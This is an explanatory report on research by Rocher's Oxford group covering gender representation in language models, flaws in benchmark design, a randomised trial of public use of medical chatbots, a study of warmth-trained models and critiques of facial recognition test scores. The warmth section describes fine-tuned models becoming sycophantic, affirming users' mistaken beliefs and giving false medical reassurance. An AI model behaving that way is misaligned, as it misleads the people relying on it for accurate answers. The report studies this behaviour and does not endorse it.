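In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) studied how language models represent gender itself. Most research on gender bias in these models looks for stereotypes, such as a link between women and housework. They drew on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that people construct gender partly through language and that biology does not fix it. The study appeared at FAccT in June 2025.

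The team tested 16 openly available models, from 60 million to 70.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model):

- four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2
- two of Facebook's RoBERTa
- four of Google's T5
- four of Meta's Llama (3.1 and 3.2)
- two from Mistral (Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B)

Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and the paper dates from May 2025, so the tests on the newest models took place between those months.

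Hafner and colleagues gave each model the start of sentences about ten sex characteristics, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and measured how likely it was to continue with "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary", "transgender" or one of three other terms. No model ranked any other term above "a man" and "a woman" in any sentence, and the largest Llama and Mistral models matched the conventional pairing of sex and gender for all ten characteristics.

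They also calculated a score for how strongly each model favors the conventional pairing. The score was positive for all 16 models and rose with size, from 0.42 for the smallest T5 to 3.22 for Mixtral. The cause is uncertain because the larger models tend to be newer and were trained on different data. But within each of the five families, the largest model scored higher than the smallest.

Part of the score probably reflects how rare words like "genderqueer" are in ordinary text. Another comparison by the team avoids this problem by measuring how the probability of the same word changes when "testosterone" replaces "estrogen". This comparison also linked "a man" mostly to male characteristics and "a woman" to female ones. Still, most people with a uterus are women, so a model that predicts text accurately will link the two. Hafner and colleagues object that a narrow link can exclude people,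 including women who cannot conceive.

Two other results are harder to explain as accurate prediction. The largest T5 model assigned every transgender and gender-diverse term a lower probability than a typical random noun, such as "windscreen" or "courthouse". The team took this as a sign that the model may not have learned that these words describe people.

They then tested 110 illnesses with sentences such as "The person who is transgender has". Compared with "a man", the transgender and gender-diverse terms shifted the models towards mental illnesses more than physical ones. Hafner and colleagues did not compare these associations with medical statistics, so some may reflect real differences in diagnosis. Others are clearly spurious, such as the lower probability GPT-2 assigned to coronavirus for all of these groups.

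The team warned that a medical system built on such a model could mistake a patient's physical illness for a mental one. But they did not test a medical system or a chatbot's answers to users. The study used only English sentences and included none of the leading commercial models.

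## What has the group found about tests of AI systems?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark from 2021, consists of grade-school maths word problems. A model gets a point when its final number exactly matches the stored answer. GSM8K's creators presented it as a way to probe language models' reasoning, which nobody can measure directly.

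Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had the same difficulty measuring traits such as personality. A high GSM8K score is good evidence that a model can solve school maths problems, but weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the same problems, or very similar ones, may have been in its training data. Models have scored significantly lower on newly written questions of the same kind.

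Rocher's group has studied how common such weaknesses are and what benchmarks fail to measure when ordinary people use a system. Rocher and the doctoral students who led this work have often commented on AI testing together.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews language model benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Andrew Bean is the first of its 42 authors and Rocher is the 41st. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) lists Rocher as a senior author with Adam Mahdi, the last author, who runs Oxford's Reasoning with Machines Lab.

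The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then filtered out papers on other topics, leaving 522. Twenty-nine specialists read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models scored on it. For each benchmark, a specialist answered 21 questions about the ability it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its creators drew.

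Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K as an example.

| Recommendation | What the review found | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested | Clear, though it mixes reading comprehension with logic |
| Measure only that ability | 21.1% required a structured format, such as JSON, for at least some answers | Arithmetic slips can also cost points |
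| Choose representative questions | 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain | Varied and checked by people, but without reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks | Written from scratch |
| Prepare for leaks into training data | No overall share given | No secret reserve of questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% did | Several runs, with the spread of results |
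| Analyse the errors | No overall share given | Not done |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% did | Compared with other maths datasets, but not linked to reasoning in general |

Some of these faults are easy to overlook. If a test requires a complicated answer format, a model can solve the problem and still get no credit. A school exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Without statistical tests, readers can't tell whether a small lead over a rival model is due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

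Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. On the lab's website, Bean and colleagues wrote that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". They note that regulators increasingly depend on benchmarks, which the EU's AI Act mentions as a basis for risk assessments. They want the creators of new benchmarks to publish a completed checklist and explain any item they skip.

The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and those that AI companies release without peer review. The coding also required judgement. Two specialists independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's figures for reused data are also inconsistent. The results section gives 42.6% for older benchmarks alone, but the recommendations give 38.2% for older benchmarks and human exams together.

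Bean and colleagues counted departures from good practice but did not measure how much these distort the scores. A benchmark can rank models correctly even if its creators ran no statistical tests. Ryan Kearns, the review's second author, has since worked on measuring validity from the scores themselves, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should also do well on the others. Scores on these benchmarks should be less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities.

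### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

Language models have done very well on medical licensing exams, which some people take as a sign of doctor-level expertise. Bean also led a randomised study of whether such models help members of the public. The team released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Rebecca Payne, a GP, is second of the eleven authors, Rocher is tenth and Mahdi is last.

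The researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage, as Reuters (2026) reported. They recruited 1,298 people, selected to represent the UK's adult population. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other method. Most of the control group used a search engine.

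The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's press release, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose a correct course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and a correct action in less than 44.2%. According to Mahdi in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the control group identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically meaningful lead over the chatbot users. Chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing an action.

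Mahdi interprets the results to mean that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them. This fits the results for diagnosis, where accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when a person used the model. It fits the results for choosing a course of action less well, because accuracy fell by about 12 points and the models were wrong in more than 40% of cases even without a user.

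The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. Participants often left out important details or got them wrong, partly because they did not know what information the model needed. People tend to reveal their symptoms gradually, while the models tested alone had received the whole scenario at once. The models sometimes gave misleading information, and they often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users could not tell which were which. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

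Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and was correctly advised to get help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and was advised that it might be a migraine and to rest in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient. The word "suddenly" mattered because a sudden onset is a warning sign of this kind of bleeding, but a doctor would normally ask how the headache began.

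In the Oxford press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher, Mahdi and Payne (2026) argued that chatbots, like new medicines, "should be tested in the real world before being deployed". The study was only a step in that direction, because the participants were not ill and were describing symptoms from a written scenario. People with real symptoms might describe them better, or worse if they were frightened.

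The main objection to the study is that its models are out of date. They were among the best available when the team ran it in late 2024, but developers have since released much stronger ones. Mahdi replies that the models' medical knowledge was already so good that it had little room to improve. That is true of diagnosis in these ten scenarios, but newer models could also be better at asking questions and explaining their advice, which is where the conversations failed. Because the study tested three older models, it cannot show how well people do with current chatbots or support the lab's summary that chatbots "still make terrible doctors".

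*MentalHospital* (2026) tested newer systems, comparing 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and eight experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical skill, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the best specialised medical model. The experts scored higher than the best language models for interviewing (4.25 against 3.72), but lower for expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and the suitability of the treatment. This suggests that gathering information from a patient was still a relative weakness of the models in 2026. The study does not repeat Bean's experiment, because the models took the clinician's role and no members of the public sought advice from them.

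### Warmth and sycophancy

Many companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Lujain Ibrahim, Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher tested whether this training also changes the accuracy of the answers, and published the results in *Nature* in April 2026. Ibrahim, the first author, ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. Hafner, the second author, contributed to the experiments and made the figures. Rocher, the last author, supervised the work and helped to conceive and edit it.

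In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer style without changing its content. According to the instructions in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, GPT-4o was to use the tone of a person's "closest and most supportive friend", acknowledge people's feelings, offer reassurance and use "we".

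The team then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. This technique, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts an existing model to imitate example answers. To confirm that the models had become warmer, the team used an automatic measure of whether a text sounds more like a friend or a stranger. Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

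Each original model and its warm version answered 500 general knowledge questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the team checked a sample of its marks against human judgements. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

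For example, most models correctly answer that coughing does not stop a heart attack. According to the Synthetic Society Lab, a warm model might instead reply that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The team also measured sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, by adding personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the same questions. In one example, the user asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London.

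| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a mistaken belief. Only about four of the 11 points in the table come from a stronger tendency to follow the user's mistake, because the warm models' error rate was already about seven points higher when the user expressed no belief.

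The study's abstract gives an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, although the average for plain questions was 7.4 percentage points. The larger figures presumably come from particular models and harder conditions. The team's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), changed this to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which describes a relative increase. The average relative increase on the four tasks was about 60%.

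### Was it the warmth or the training?

Any additional training can damage a model, so a higher error rate alone would not show that warmth was the cause. To separate the effect of warmth from that of training, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates rose by at most three points and fell by as much as 13. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons.

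This makes it unlikely that the training process or the choice of conversations caused the damage. It is less certain that warmth alone did, because the two styles may differ in other ways, as the team acknowledges. Warm answers were shorter, for instance, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the original models, but warm training still added seven points to the error rate after the team adjusted for length. The team also had to use a gentler training setting for the cold version of GPT-4o than for the warm one, which makes that comparison less reliable. They checked only 50 of the warm rewrites by hand, so a few rewrites may have contained new mistakes.

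The warm models performed about as well as the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

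As in the medical study, the models date from 2024, so the results do not measure how accurate or sycophantic current chatbots are. Large companies may use more elaborate training that rewards warmth and accuracy together. The team expects many smaller developers of companion apps to keep using simple methods like those in the study. This is plausible, but the team did not test any of those apps. The team also acknowledges that messages combining a factual question, an emotion and a personal disclosure may be rare in practice.

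OpenAI withdrew a personality update to ChatGPT in 2025 because it had made the chatbot too sycophantic. This shows that sycophancy can occur in a public product, but not that warmth caused it. The paper's title became more cautious between the preprint, where warmth makes models "less reliable", and *Nature*, where it "can reduce accuracy". In the press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner wrote that making AI systems friendlier "is not as simple as it sounds" and called for systematic tests of small changes in a model's personality.

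### Facial recognition scores

The group has made a similar argument about facial recognition. In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) criticised the use of laboratory results to justify its use by police. The best systems reach up to 99.95% accuracy in standard evaluations, the best known of which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

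Canmetin and colleagues argued that these scores do not reflect how well facial recognition works on the street. NIST's test images are mostly police mugshots, and 14% come from webcams at service desks. Surveillance cameras film people in motion, in poor light or with their faces partly covered. NIST's gallery of up to 12 million faces is also smaller than some that companies search online, and Rocher's scaling law predicts that accuracy falls as the gallery grows. London's Metropolitan Police also relies on tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which were run in live settings but included few teenagers and no children under 12.

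As evidence of failure in practice, the article cites an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's trials, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. That figure comes from early trials, so it is weak evidence about newer systems. It also measures something different from the laboratory score. If a camera scans 10,000 people, two of whom are wanted, and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it will produce about ten false alerts and at most two correct ones. It will still have judged about 99.9% of the faces correctly. Most alerts can therefore be wrong even if the system is as accurate on the street as in the laboratory. The share of correct alerts still matters more to the people whom the police stop.

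The article also warns that systems may be less accurate for ethnic minorities because of unrepresentative training data. Three years earlier, the lawyer Stewart Baker had disputed part of this argument in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022). He attributed most of the differences between groups to a couple of technical issues and pointed to recent improvements. His objection does not affect the points about image quality and gallery size.

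Canmetin and colleagues proposed tests that match each intended use and, possibly, legal minimums for accuracy where errors have serious consequences. They also want independent researchers to have secure access to data from systems already in use. Without such research, they wrote, decisions will continue to depend on "out-of-context lab results".
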